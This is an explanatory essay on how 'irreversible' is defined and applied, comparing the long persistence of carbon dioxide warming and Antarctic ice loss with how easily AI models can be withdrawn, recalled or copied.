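# Irreversibility in Climate Change and in Artificial Intelligence

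## What it means for a change to be irreversible

Irreversibility is the difficulty, and sometimes the impossibility, of returning a system to an earlier state after it has changed. The idea began as a neutral one in the nineteenth-century physics of heat. It now also appears in warnings about climate change, the warming that follows mainly from burning coal, oil and gas. Similar warnings concern artificial intelligence (AI), in particular the general-purpose models that write text, produce computer code and carry out tasks on a computer. People who worry about either one tend to say that some mistakes cannot be reversed, which raises the question of whether a warmed climate or a mishandled AI is harder to undo.

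Informed people disagree about whether changes to the climate or changes from AI are harder to reverse. Some say the climate, because the physical damage lasts for centuries, while people can switch an AI system off. Others say AI, because a loss of human control over very capable systems would be permanent. A third group thinks that institutions' investments and habits make both kinds of change hard to reverse, so the contrast between physics and software matters less than it seems.

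This disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it comes from the word "irreversible" itself. Anyone who calls a change irreversible has already decided how long is too long to wait for recovery, what counts as recovery, and whether human repair counts. People rarely state these decisions, and two people who make them differently can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

### The two IPCC definitions

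The most prominent definitions come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The panel has made one change to its wording, which is more important than it looks.

The IPCC's *WGI AR5 glossary*, part of the physical-science volume of its 2013–14 report, gives the older definition. It concerns a "perturbed state of a dynamical system", roughly a system that something has pushed away from where it was. For a given timescale, such a state counts as irreversible if nature would need "significantly longer" to undo the change (a time T) than the change took to happen (a time D). The glossary sets the timescale of interest for that volume at centuries to millennia.

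The IPCC's *Annex VII: Glossary* (2021) omits the time the change took to occur from its definition. A perturbed state now counts as irreversible if nature would need "substantially longer" to undo it than the timescale that matters for the question at hand (a time H). The entry no longer specifies that timescale, so anyone who uses the word has to supply it.

In 2013, the test for irreversibility was whether natural recovery would take much longer than the change took to arrive. In 2021, it became whether recovery would take much longer than the time horizon that matters to the person asking. The newer test therefore depends on a horizon that person chooses, rather than on how quickly the change happened.

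The 2013 and 2021 wordings can give opposite results, as two examples with made-up numbers show. In the first, a lake turns salty over two thousand years as its region dries out, and it would need two thousand years of wetter weather to turn fresh again. T equals D, so the change is reversible under the 2013 wording. For a town that drinks from the lake and plans a century ahead, T is twenty times H, so the change is irreversible under the 2021 wording. In the second, fire crosses a dry grassland in five hours, and the grass needs two years to grow back. T is about 3,500 times D, so, counterintuitively, the damage is irreversible under the 2013 wording. With a horizon of a century, it is reversible under the 2021 wording.

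A defender of the older wording could reply that the remark about centuries and millennia was meant to exclude grass fires. That seems fair, but then the time horizon is what excludes them, and D could be removed without much loss.

The choice of definition hardly matters for carbon dioxide. People have added most of the extra gas within about two centuries, and a sizeable share of it stays in the air for more than a thousand years, so T exceeds both D and any ordinary planning horizon. *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'*, a 2014 explainer from the American radio programme The World, quotes the IPCC's conclusion, reached under the older definition, that "most aspects of the climate change resulting from CO2 emissions are irreversible", and adds that this "doesn't mean irreversible for the rest of time".

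The choice between the two tests matters a great deal for AI because software changes tend to happen fast. A company can put a model on a public website in an afternoon, and nearly any recovery is long compared with a D of one afternoon. Under the 2013 test, almost every change in AI would therefore count as irreversible, including changes that people could undo within a month. Any comparison of the two fields has to use something like the 2021 form, with the horizon stated each time.

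### Natural recovery and human repair

Both IPCC definitions count only natural processes. This suits physical scientists, who want to know what the Earth would do if people left it alone and can treat deliberate repair as a separate question. But it makes very little sense for software, because no natural process withdraws a faulty AI system or gives a hospital back the staff it let go when it installed one. Read literally, the IPCC wording would make every change that AI causes irreversible, because people would have to undo it.

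The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lists being difficult or impossible to reverse among the features that can make a risk "systemic". A risk has this feature if, once it materialises, it creates persistent changes that "require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate", or that are permanent. The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

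The word "remediate" includes human repair, so the AI definition counts everything people might do to reverse a change, while the climate definition counts none of it. Using each field's own definition therefore biases the comparison. It is better to give two recovery times in each case, one for nature alone and one with deliberate help.

### How researchers use the word

Most researchers don't say which test of irreversibility they have in mind. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, screened the full text of 996 articles and kept the 91 in which one of the two words mattered to the argument. Of these, 68 (74.7%) never define either word, yet more than half of the 91 use one as a key criterion of the research. About 55% attach a timescale of decades, centuries or millennia, and about 19%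 give no timescale or an unclear one.

The "three quarters" figure probably overstates the problem in the climate literature. Only 14.3% of the papers in the sample are about the atmosphere and climate, while 41.6% are about living things. Buhr and colleagues also found that climate scientists tend to tie the word to timescales that matter to society, while ecologists are often vague about time.

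The minority who define the term use different tests, some of which count human repair. Under one definition that the review quotes, from a 2010 paper by Yaron and colleagues on changes below the ground surface, a change is irreversible only if it resists both natural recovery and clean-up. Another, from a 2022 paper by Schwinger and colleagues, concerns overshoot, a period in which warming exceeds a target before coming back below it. In their simulations, people emit too much carbon dioxide and later remove the excess. They call a feature of the Earth system reversible if it ends up, within ordinary year-to-year variation, where it would have been without the excess. This does not require a return to the climate of 1850, because the simulated world without the excess has warmed too, and any change common to both worlds does not affect the comparison.

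Whether a change counts as irreversible under the IPCC's 2021 definition also depends on the time horizon. The review cites two influential studies of climate tipping points that distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Damage that lasts 500 years is irreversible on a fifty-year horizon but reversible on a 10,000-year one. Fewer changes therefore count as irreversible on a longer horizon, even though a person who looks that far ahead presumably cares more about those five centuries of damage than someone who looks ahead only fifty years. Because the definition concerns only durations, it is a poor measure of how bad a change is.

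In practice, people use "irreversible" as if it measured how bad a change is. Buhr and colleagues call it a "thick" concept, the philosophers' term for one that both describes and judges. In a separate group of 319 papers that used the terms only in passing, 38.1% contained a warning. This is no reason to distrust the warnings, but a reader who finds the word unexplained, in either field, should ask how long the recovery would take and who would have to bring it about.

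### Slow, endless, or too expensive

A system that has not recovered may just be slow, with a recovery time that is long but finite. Or it may have entered what probability theory calls an absorbing state, which a system never leaves, so its recovery time is infinite. Extinction is the usual example. Buhr and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction between "relative" irreversibility, which depends on a human timescale, and "categorical" or "terminal" irreversibility. They add that even the permanence of extinction is disputed, since the developers of de-extinction technologies claim to be able to bring species back.

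It is hard to tell by observation whether a state is absorbing or merely very sticky. Suppose that recovery happens by chance, with the same probability p every year. The average wait is then 1/p years, which is a century if p is 1% and ten thousand years if p is 0.01%. If p is zero, the state is absorbing and recovery never comes. A century without recovery is certain if p is zero, but it is also about 99% likely if p is 0.01%, so observing one barely helps to distinguish the two cases. Many recoveries are gradual, as when a forest regrows, and an observer can then at least see whether recovery is under way. To show that a state is absorbing, one needs an argument, based on the mechanism, that recovery is impossible.

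This matters for claims about AI because the permanent change that people fear most has not happened, so nobody can observe it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". That wording covers an absorbing state, which can never be left, but also a state that people might escape after a long and damaging struggle.

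People can also know how to reverse a change and still not do it because it costs more than anyone will pay. For example, a government could drain a reservoir and rebuild the villages it flooded, but governments very rarely do. One phrase for this in the environmental literature is "too costly to reverse", and the ecologists Miller and Bestelmeyer, whom the review quotes, observe that reversibility often depends on costs and public support. Changes commonly become too costly to reverse through lock-in, where past investments and habits make changing course much more expensive than it was at the start.

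Unlike an absorbing state, which more spending cannot reverse, practical irreversibility of this sort can end. If the price of the repair falls, or the public becomes more willing to pay, a change that looked permanent for fifty years becomes reversible even though the physics or the software has not changed. Judging whether a change is practically irreversible therefore requires a forecast of prices and politics, while judging whether it is an absorbing state requires an account of the mechanisms involved.

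### A felled forest and a deleted file

The definitions can classify the same felled forest differently. If loggers clear it in a month and the soil and some seed survive, a closed canopy might return in eighty years, and the mixture of old trees, dead wood and deep litter in perhaps four hundred. The felling is irreversible by the 2013 test, since even eighty years is nearly a thousand times longer than a month. By the 2021 test, it is irreversible for a landowner with a ten-year plan but reversible for someone who thinks in millennia. Under the European wording, it also matters whether replanting takes extraordinary effort, and for the canopy it probably doesn't.

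All of that assumes that "the forest" means the trees. If a beetle lived only in that wood, the logging that left an eighty-year gap in the canopy also drove the beetle extinct, which is an absorbing state. One event can have several recovery times, so whether it is reversible depends on which part we want back.

In the other case, someone deletes a file by mistake, which takes a second, and restores it from a backup ten minutes later. No natural process would have brought the file back, so under both IPCC definitions, taken literally, the deletion was irreversible. That is absurd, and it shows how badly definitions written for natural systems such as glaciers fit software. If human help counts, the recovery time is ten minutes. Without a backup, it is however long it takes to make the file again, if anyone still knows how.

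Copies make it easy to reverse the loss of a file but hard to reverse its release. If someone deletes a file to be rid of it and a backup remains, the deletion has not worked. If strangers also hold copies, nobody can be sure that any later deletion will work.

### Model weights

An AI model is, in this respect, a file of learned numbers called weights. Modern models are networks of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each weight sets the strength of a connection between two units. The weights are useless at the start of training. The developer feeds the model examples, and each time the model gets something wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main stage of training uses billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months, and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised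 chips. Further training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Running one copy of the model takes only a small fraction of the hardware used to train it. A computer loads the file, passes the user's request through the numbers and produces an answer. This step, called inference, requires suitable chips, and more of them for models that reason at length before answering. It doesn't require the training data or repeating the training, and copying the file costs almost nothing.

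Reversibility therefore depends heavily on who holds the file. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and everyone else sends requests to the developer's service through a website or a programming interface. The developer can stop that service and easily restart it later, because the weights remain in storage unless the developer deletes every copy. Even then, a developer who has kept the data and the training code can recover in a few months by paying for another training run.

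Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that such models "cannot be recalled once released". The developer can take down the original download page, but this does not delete the copies on other people's disks.

The line between the two is not sharp, because another model can acquire a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". According to the same report, some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. The student must already have had considerable training of its own, so a developer can't use distillation to build a leading model from scratch. Still, if a company withdraws a closed model, or even deletes it, other people's models keep whatever they have already learned from its answers.

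## Why carbon dioxide and its warming last for centuries

The case that climate change is harder to undo than AI starts with the chemistry of carbon dioxide. A developer can end all use of a closed model within hours by switching it off. But if every country stopped burning coal, oil and gas today, a large share of the extra carbon dioxide would still be in the air a thousand years from now, and probably most of the warming would remain too. Later decisions can do little to change this unless people deliberately remove the gas.

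Solomon, Plattner and colleagues (2009) reported in *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions* that the warming lasts at least a thousand years after emissions stop. They cite earlier studies that had pointed to this conclusion, but add that few people appreciated it. Susan Solomon, the lead author, told reporters that people were wrong to imagine "the climate would go back to normal in 100 years, 200 years" after emissions stopped (Mongabay, *Many global warming impacts may be irreversible in next 1000 years*, 2009).

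### Where the carbon goes

Chemical reactions in the air eventually destroy most other greenhouse gases. Methane decays with a timescale of about twelve years, so only about 0.02% of a release is left after a century. No such reaction destroys carbon dioxide, which only moves between the air, the ocean and the land, as Joos, Roth and colleagues explain in *Carbon dioxide and climate impulse response functions* (2013). The sinks that take up carbon from the air work at vastly different speeds.

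Land plants and the surface of the ocean absorb carbon dioxide fastest, over a few years to a few decades. Extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow, so wood and soil store more carbon. The gas also dissolves into the top layer of the sea until the water and air are roughly in balance. In the models that Joos and colleagues compared, the land takes up nearly 20 of every 100 tonnes emitted within twenty years, and the ocean about another 20. After that, the land takes up little more. It holds about 23 tonnes after a century and 16 after a thousand years, partly because warmth speeds up the decay of dead leaves and soil. In some simulations, the land ends up releasing carbon overall.

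The deep ocean can hold far more carbon dioxide, but surface water reaches it slowly, mostly by sinking in a few cold regions near the poles. According to *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* (Palazzo Corner et al., 2023), the sunken water then stays away from the surface for centuries or millennia. The ocean is the main sink after the first two decades, but it needs many centuries to absorb its share. It holds 33 of the 100 tonnes after one century and 59 after ten centuries.

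Chemistry limits how much carbon dioxide the ocean can absorb, however long it has. Dissolved carbon dioxide reacts with carbonate ions to form bicarbonate, which allows the water to absorb more of the gas. As the ocean absorbs more, fewer carbonate ions remain, and it can take up less of each additional tonne. Solomon and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the emitted carbon remains in the air when the air and ocean reach equilibrium, after roughly a thousand years. RealClimate's *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unstoppable* (2009), an explainer on a blog by climate scientists, gives a range of 10–30%.

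Two much slower processes remove this remainder. In the first, seawater made more acidic by absorbed carbon dioxide dissolves some of the carbonate shells that dead plankton have left on the sea floor. This replaces the lost carbonate ions, so the ocean can absorb more gas. In the second, rain containing carbon dioxide weathers silicate rocks, rivers carry the products to the sea, and the carbon ends up in new limestone. The first process takes thousands of years and the second hundreds of thousands. Joos and colleagues give one range for both, from many millennia to a hundred thousand years.

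### A formula for what remains

Joos and colleagues compared fifteen models of the climate and the carbon cycle to find out how much of a carbon dioxide release is still in the air after a given time. They held carbon dioxide at its 2010 level of 389 parts per million, added 100 billion tonnes of carbon at once, and subtracted the results of a run without the addition. The release equals roughly a decade of emissions at today's rate and raises the concentration by 47 parts per million.

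The share that remains after t years is called the impulse response function, or IRF. The curve that best fits the average of the models is:

IRF(t) = 0.2173 + 0.2240 e^(−t/394.4) + 0.2824 e^(−t/36.54) + 0.2763 e^(−t/4.304)

The four numbers in front of the terms add up to 1, so all of the carbon is in the air at the start. About 28% of it then decays with a timescale of 4.3 years (the time it takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting value), another 28% with a timescale of 37 years, and 22% with one of 394 years. The last 22% doesn't decay at all. Joos and colleagues caution that the terms are only a convenient way to fit the curve, though they roughly match the surface ocean, the land and the deep ocean as carbon sinks.

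After 100 years, 40.9 billion tonnes remain, or about 41%. The constant contributes 21.7 billion, the 394-year term 17.4 billion and the 37-year term 1.8 billion, while the 4.3-year term has practically vanished. After 1,000 years, 23.5 billion tonnes remain, 21.7 billion from the constant and 1.8 billion from the 394-year term. The table also gives the best estimates by Joos and colleagues of the warming from the same release and of the sea level rise caused by water expanding as it warms.

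| Years after the release | Carbon still in the air (billion tonnes) | Warming (°C) | Sea-level rise from expansion (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59.6 | 0.19 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 48.7 | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 40.9 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 28.0 | 0.15 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 23.5 | 0.14 | 4.6 |

About 40% of the carbon leaves the air in the first two decades, but removal then slows as the fast sinks fill up and removal depends more on the slow ones. If 40% of the remaining carbon left every two decades, only 8% of the original amount would be left after a century.

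The models differ considerably in how much of the emitted carbon dioxide remains in the air. Their estimates are 41%, give or take 13 points, after a century and 25%, give or take 9 points, after a thousand years (the fitted curve runs slightly below the models' average by then). The formula is more than a decade old, although the IPCC noted in its 2021 assessment that nobody had produced a new estimate of this kind since.

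The carbon represented by the constant term stays in the air for a very long time but does eventually leave. Taken literally, the term would be an absorbing state, with 21.7% of the carbon remaining there forever. But the curve is valid only for the first thousand years, and it leaves out most of the carbon removal by sediments and rocks.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the world otherwise stays as it was in 2010. Joos and colleagues also modelled a release of 5,000 billion tonnes, about as much carbon as all conventional fossil fuels contain. Averaged over the first century, the share left in the air was about twice as large as after a release of 100 billion tonnes under the same conditions. When one model simulated a future with very high emissions, more than 80% of an extra 100 billion tonnes was still in the air after a thousand years. So the more carbon people emit, the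 more slowly natural processes remove each tonne of it.

### Why the surface stays warm

Between year 20 and year 1,000 in the table, the carbon in the air falls by about 60%, but the warming falls by only about a quarter. Scientists already knew that carbon dioxide lingers, and RealClimate dates the first model prediction of its long tail to 1992. The less familiar finding in Solomon and colleagues' 2009 paper was that temperature does not fall in step with the concentration. In their simulations, emissions grew by 2% a year until the concentration peaked at between 450 and 1,200 parts per million, and emissions then stopped abruptly. In every case, the global temperature then stayed constant to within about half a degree until the year 3000.

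The warming lasts because two effects nearly cancel. Carbon dioxide traps heat, and the surface warms until it sheds as much heat as it receives. For a long time, though, the ocean draws heat away from the surface, keeping it cooler than the carbon dioxide in the air would otherwise make it. As the deep water warms, it draws away less heat, so the surface warms. Meanwhile, carbon sinks lower the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, which cools the surface.

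Suppose that doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the world by 3°C, a middling estimate. The release of 100 billion tonnes would then eventually cause 0.49°C of warming if all of it stayed in the air. The ocean slows the surface warming, so after twenty years the actual warming is only about 0.2°C. By then the sinks have removed enough of the gas that the rest could sustain only about 0.30°C. That figure falls to 0.21°C after a century, which is close to the actual warming, and to 0.13°C after a thousand years, while the temperature itself hardly changes.

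It is less clear why the two effects are nearly equal. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to heat and carbon entering the deep ocean through the same slow mixing. That can't explain the match fully, because plants on land also take up carbon, and ocean mixing has little to do with their growth. In *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment* (2026), Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues separated the effects in ten models. On average, fifty years after emissions stop, the unfinished warming of the ocean adds 0.216°C and the fall in carbon dioxide takes away 0.231°C. They call the match a physical coincidence. If they are right, it may not hold over several centuries.

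If carbon dioxide peaked at about 450 parts per million, Solomon and colleagues expect that southern Europe, northern Africa and western Australia would lose about 8–10% of their dry-season rain. Because the temperature would stay flat, the loss would last for centuries. In the American Dust Bowl of the 1930s, rainfall was about 10% lower for ten to twenty years.

### The warming "in the pipeline"

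Stopping emissions would mostly prevent further warming. The common belief that much more is already unavoidable comes from confusing two experiments.

In one experiment, carbon dioxide is held at its present concentration. Sinks continually remove the gas from the air, so people have to keep emitting enough to replace it. The surface then continues to warm for centuries, until the ocean has finished warming in response. If people maintained the concentration this way after releasing 100 billion tonnes, the warming would approach 0.49°C instead of levelling off near 0.2°C.

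If people stop emitting carbon dioxide, its concentration in the air falls. The further change in global temperature after net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero is called the zero emissions commitment. According to Palazzo Corner and colleagues, the IPCC's best estimate of it is about zero. The panel gave a probability of more than 66% that the change over the first fifty years would be less than 0.3°C in either direction. This range applies to total emissions of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, which cause about 2°C of warming.

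The confusion has an innocent cause. *Cumulative carbon as a policy framework for achieving climate stabilization* (2012) explains that researchers long had to feed concentrations into their climate models because the models could not yet calculate them from emissions. Researchers naturally asked what would happen if concentrations stayed constant, and the answer was much more warming. Even specialists have confused this with what would happen if emissions stopped. A RealClimate explainer meant to reassure readers credited Solomon's paper with finding that temperature would keep rising if emissions stopped at once, although temperatures in the paper's simulations stay roughly constant. People still use the phrase "in the pipeline" for both experiments.

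Sanderson and colleagues estimate how both quantities would change if the warming so far were a smaller part of the eventual total than scientists had thought, by a tenth. The warming still to come at a constant concentration would grow by about 0.5°C, but the zero emissions commitment after fifty years would grow by only about 0.05°C. New research suggesting that the ocean is delaying more warming than expected therefore barely changes how much warming to expect after emissions stop.

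Burning fossil fuels also produces sulphate particles, which cool the planet and wash out of the air within weeks. If the burning stopped suddenly, that cooling would end almost at once. The warming from methane and other short-lived gases would fade too, and Palazzo Corner and colleagues note that it is about as large today as the cooling from the particles. But the warming would fade more slowly, so the temperature could rise for a while before it settled.

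This weakens the climate argument in one respect, because nearly all further warming depends on future emissions, which people can still avoid. RealClimate compares climate change to a ratchet that people can't easily turn back but can stop winding up. It also strengthens the argument, because the same balance that stops the warming once emissions stop also prevents the climate from recovering for a very long time.

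### Estimates of the temperature after net zero

Recent estimates differ on whether the temperature rises or falls slightly after CO2 emissions stop. *Revised estimates of temperature changes under net zero CO2 emissions* (Borowiak, King and colleagues, 2025) found a median change of −0.19°C fifty years after emissions stop abruptly, with a range from −0.44 to 0.04°C. *A normalised framework for the Zero Emissions Commitment* (Williams, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) found an average change of −0.11°C across nine models over the same period, with a range from −0.3 to 0.28°C.

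These two results conflict less than they seem to. The averages are 0.08°C apart, while the nine models typically differ from their own average by 0.19°C. Part of the gap may arise because Borowiak and colleagues filtered out natural fluctuations on several timescales. These fluctuations matter because the signal is so small. In the experiment by Joos and colleagues, temperatures in the models with the most realistic atmospheres varied naturally by several tenths of a degree. After a century, one of these models was about 0.4°C warmer than the average response, largely by chance.

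Fluctuations explain only part of the disagreement between models. Williams and colleagues trace most of it to how quickly the ocean's uptake of heat declines, how much heat the planet loses to space as it warms, and whether the land keeps absorbing carbon or becomes saturated. In the set that Sanderson and colleagues studied, eight models cool after emissions stop because the fall in carbon dioxide outweighs the decline in ocean heat uptake, and two warm because it doesn't.

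*Hot extremes under sustained net-zero CO2 emissions in UKESM*, published on December 3, 2026, reports runs of a British climate model that start from between 1.5 and 5°C of warming. In every run, the world keeps warming after emissions stop, and it warms faster when it starts out hotter. Most of the warming occurs in the Southern Hemisphere, while northern land cools slightly. This is only one model, but its results make it hard to say we know whether the world will warm or cool after emissions stop.

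Simulations that stop emissions abruptly are also artificial. Palazzo Corner and colleagues describe experiments in which emissions decline gradually. Much of the adjustment has already taken place by the time emissions reach zero, and the temperature ends up at about the same level as after an abrupt stop. The temperature beyond the first fifty years is more uncertain. In some long simulations, it falls for a century and then starts to rise again without new emissions.

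Warming seems less persistent if all greenhouse gases reach net zero this century, as the 2015 Paris Agreement intends. The Salata Institute's *Net zero could put global temperatures on a long, slow decline* (2026) reports that for this scenario, Nathaniel Tarshish of Harvard University and his co-authors estimated in July 2026 that temperatures would fall by at least 0.6°C over several centuries. *Cooling after net zero* (2025), a conference abstract by Tarshish, Jeevanjee and Fung, explains that the long-term trend was an open question because models show a nearly constant temperature for the first decades after net zero but disagree about the centuries that follow.

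Borowiak and Williams differ from Tarshish mostly because they studied a different scenario. They looked at carbon dioxide alone, over fifty years. Tarshish looked centuries ahead and included methane and other short-lived gases, whose warming fades once people emit less of them. Net zero for all greenhouse gases is also a stricter target than net zero for carbon dioxide. Farming will probably always release some methane and nitrous oxide, and to balance them, people would have to take more carbon dioxide out of the air than they put in. Schleussner and colleagues (2024) write in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* that net zero for carbon dioxide holds the temperature at its peak, while net zero for all greenhouse gases lets it decline.

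### How much of the warming counts as irreversible

Whether the warming is irreversible depends on the horizon and on what counts as recovery. If recovery means returning to nineteenth-century temperatures within a century, none of these estimates comes close. Even the largest cooling in Borowiak's range, 0.44°C in fifty years, would undo less than a quarter of a 2°C warming, and the median would undo about a tenth. The dispute over whether the temperature drifts up or down is important for calculating how much carbon people can still emit, but it hardly affects the claim of irreversibility.

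Over several centuries, whether warming counts as reversible depends more on which temperature people want to return to. If warming peaked at 1.9°C and then fell by 0.6°C, the world would be back below the Paris limit of 1.5°C. Someone who cares about that limit could fairly call the overshoot reversible, but for someone who wants the climate of 1850 back, the world would still be 1.3°C too warm.

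Some of the cooling that Tarshish projects would come from falling levels of short-lived gases, and some from people deliberately removing carbon dioxide. Solomon and colleagues defined irreversible as lasting beyond the year 3000 and explicitly excluded deliberate removal. Their claim covers only carbon dioxide left to itself, so it can still hold despite the new result. A newspaper headline saying that net zero will "reverse" global warming would be a different claim.

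Henrie (2026), in *Centuries of global heating from Carbon Majors*, used a model to trace warming to the past emissions of 178 producers of oil, gas, coal and cement. The warming effect of those emissions will presumably outlast most of the companies, since in every scenario she tried it was still present in 2500, when her simulations ended.

The global average can also hide changes that matter more to the people living through them. In the British model, the hottest days of the year cool by more than 1°C per century in several northern regions, mainly because the simulation starts with farmland cut back to its pre-industrial extent and forests spread. That can't be relied on while people need the farmland for food. In Australian-led thousand-year simulations, heatwaves did not decline meaningfully after net zero, and in some regions they grew worse for centuries if net zero came in 2050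 or later, according to SciTechDaily's *Delaying net zero could lock the planet into 1000 years*.

The ocean responds even more slowly. The University of Melbourne's *Reaching net zero sooner limits long-lasting El Niño-like shift in the Pacific* (2026) describes simulations in which heat stored in the deep ocean keeps altering winds and rainfall over the tropical Pacific for hundreds of years after emissions stop. Sea level keeps rising for even longer. In the table, seawater has expanded about two and a half times as much after a thousand years as after a century, even though the air has cooled, and that excludes melting ice. The Salata Institute adds the same warning to Tarshish's hopeful result, noting that as the air slowly cools, the ocean will keep absorbing heat and carbon dioxide, so the sea will keep rising and growing more acidic.

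## Why ice sheets do not regrow when the temperature returns

Warming from carbon dioxide lasts because the gas stays in the air, and removing it would cool the surface again. Smith, Bilge and colleagues (2026) simulated such a removal in *Response of ice sheets, sea-ice and sea level in climate stabilisation* and found that surface temperatures generally fell as carbon dioxide levels did.

Ice sheets are a stronger reason to think that climate change is harder to undo than AI, because restoring the old temperature may not restore the old ice. This is called hysteresis, which means that a system's state depends on its past conditions as well as its current ones.

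An ice sheet gains ice from snowfall and loses it by melting and by shedding icebergs into the sea. *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* (Stokes, Bamber and colleagues, 2025) reports that Greenland holds enough ice to raise the sea by 7.4 metres, West Antarctica 5.3 metres and East Antarctica 52.2 metres. About 230 million people live less than a metre above sea level. The ice sheets now lose mass about four times as fast as they did in the 1990s.

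### Two feedbacks

Air over an ice sheet gets colder with height, by roughly 6 to 8 °C per kilometre. The top of a thick ice sheet is therefore cold partly because the ice is thick. If warming melts more ice than the snow replaces, the surface sinks. A surface that has sunk by 500 metres lies in air 3 to 4 °C warmer, so it melts faster and sinks further. Past a certain point, the melting and sinking continue even if the climate stops changing.

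When an ice sheet melts, it leaves bare rock at low altitude, where summers are warm. New ice can form only where snow survives the summer, so the climate has to cool until the snowline drops to the rock. The old ice sheet could persist in a warmer climate than that because its surface was high enough to stay cold.

The other feedback involves the ocean. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on rock below sea level, and in many places the rock slopes down towards the interior. The grounding line is where the ice starts to float. Beyond it, the ice forms a floating shelf that holds back the ice behind it by rubbing against islands and the sides of its bay.

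Warm seawater melts the shelf from below. A thinner shelf holds back less ice, and the grounding line retreats inland. The rock deepens in that direction, so the ice at the new grounding line is thicker and flows into the sea faster. The ice behind it thins until it floats too, and the grounding line retreats again. Glaciologists call this marine ice sheet instability. The retreat stops where the rock slopes upwards again, or where a strong enough shelf still holds the ice back. To reverse the retreat, the ice would have to grow thick enough to rest on the bottom in deep water while the sea kept melting it from below.

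When ice melts, the rock beneath it rises because it carries less weight. This makes the water shallower and slows further loss. Stokes and colleagues cite simulations in which this effect slows West Antarctica's losses by up to 40% over several centuries if emissions are low. If emissions are high, the ice retreats faster than the rock can rise. Scientists disagree about whether tall ice cliffs would collapse under their own weight and speed up the loss. Stokes and colleagues report no evidence that such collapses are happening now.

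### A loop with two branches

In *The hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet*, Garbe, Albrecht and colleagues (2020) used a computer model to find the temperatures at which Antarctica would lose and regain its ice. They warmed the simulated world by 0.0001 degrees a year, about 200 times more slowly than the real world warmed over the past half-century, so that the ice could nearly keep up. At every full degree, they also ran the model at a fixed temperature until the ice stopped changing. Once all the ice was gone, they cooled the continent at the same rate.

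As the temperature rose, the Antarctic ice sheet at first grew slightly, because warmer air brings more snow. Between 1 and 2.5 °C of warming, the grounding lines in West Antarctica retreated far inland, and at around 2 °C much of West Antarctica's ice was bound to collapse eventually. Between 6 and 9 °C, the surface of East Antarctica sank into warmer air, and the continent lost more than 70% of its ice, enough to raise sea level by over 40 metres. Above 10 °C, almost no ice was left.

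As the temperature fell, the ice returned at lower temperatures than those at which it had disappeared. West Antarctica's ice did not regain its modern extent until the world was at least 1 °C colder than before industrialisation. So about 2 °C of warming is enough to remove much of it, but regrowing it would then take at least 3 °C of cooling. The table compares the ice during warming and cooling at the same temperatures.

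| Warming above pre-industrial | As the world warms | As the world cools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | The Filchner–Ronne Ice Shelf is largely intact | The shelf has not returned |
| 2 °C | Ice fills the Wilkes basin in East Antarctica | Part of the basin is still empty |
| 4 °C | Ice fills the Aurora basin, also in East Antarctica | Much of that basin is empty too |
| 6 °C | Most of East Antarctica's ice remains | Antarctica holds over 20 metres of sea level less ice |

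Whether the ice loss is reversible also depends on what counts as recovery. When Garbe and colleagues held the temperature at its pre-industrial level for long enough, Antarctica regained nearly all of its original volume, but the ice lay in different places. Most of the loss could therefore be called reversible, given a very long wait, if the only concern is average sea level, but not if the aim is to restore West Antarctica.

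Garbe and colleagues suggest that today's ice sheet may be a legacy of the last ice age, when the world was 3 to 4 °C colder. If so, West Antarctica's ice could survive in the pre-industrial climate but could not have formed in it. At a fixed pre-industrial temperature, a collapsed West Antarctica would then be in an absorbing state and never recover, though a colder climate could still restore it. Robert DeConto, one of Stokes's co-authors, said in remarks printed by Polar Journal that parts of the ice sheets may not recover until the next ice age.

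The experiment's cooling branch starts from a continent with no ice at all, which would take more than 10 °C of warming, so it doesn't test what would happen if only West Antarctica lost its ice and the world then cooled.

### One ice sheet, many thresholds

In February 2026, Ricarda Winkelmann and three co-authors, including Garbe, published separate thresholds for 18 Antarctic drainage basins, regions that each drain ice to the sea by their own routes. They used the same ice-sheet model as before, raised the global temperature in small steps and mapped how much ice each basin would lose in the long run. *New study identifies sequence of critical thresholds for Antarctic ice basins* (2026), a statement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), explains that some basins lose ice gradually as the world warms. Others have a tipping point, beyond which the loss speeds up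 out of proportion to the warming and can be irreversible for centuries to millennia.

The lowest thresholds are in West Antarctica's Ronne basin and Amundsen Sea basin, which contains the Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers. The first threshold may lie between 1 and 2 °C of warming, and the world has already warmed by about 1.3 °C. Crossing it would commit about 40% of West Antarctica's marine ice to long-term loss. *Different Regions of Antarctica Have Distinct Tipping Points for Irreversible Ice Loss* (2026), a summary by the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, puts the resulting sea-level rise at roughly 2 metres. In East Antarctica, sectors with enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres are at risk if warming stays between 2 and 5 °C. Ice loss in one basin can also trigger loss in its neighbours.

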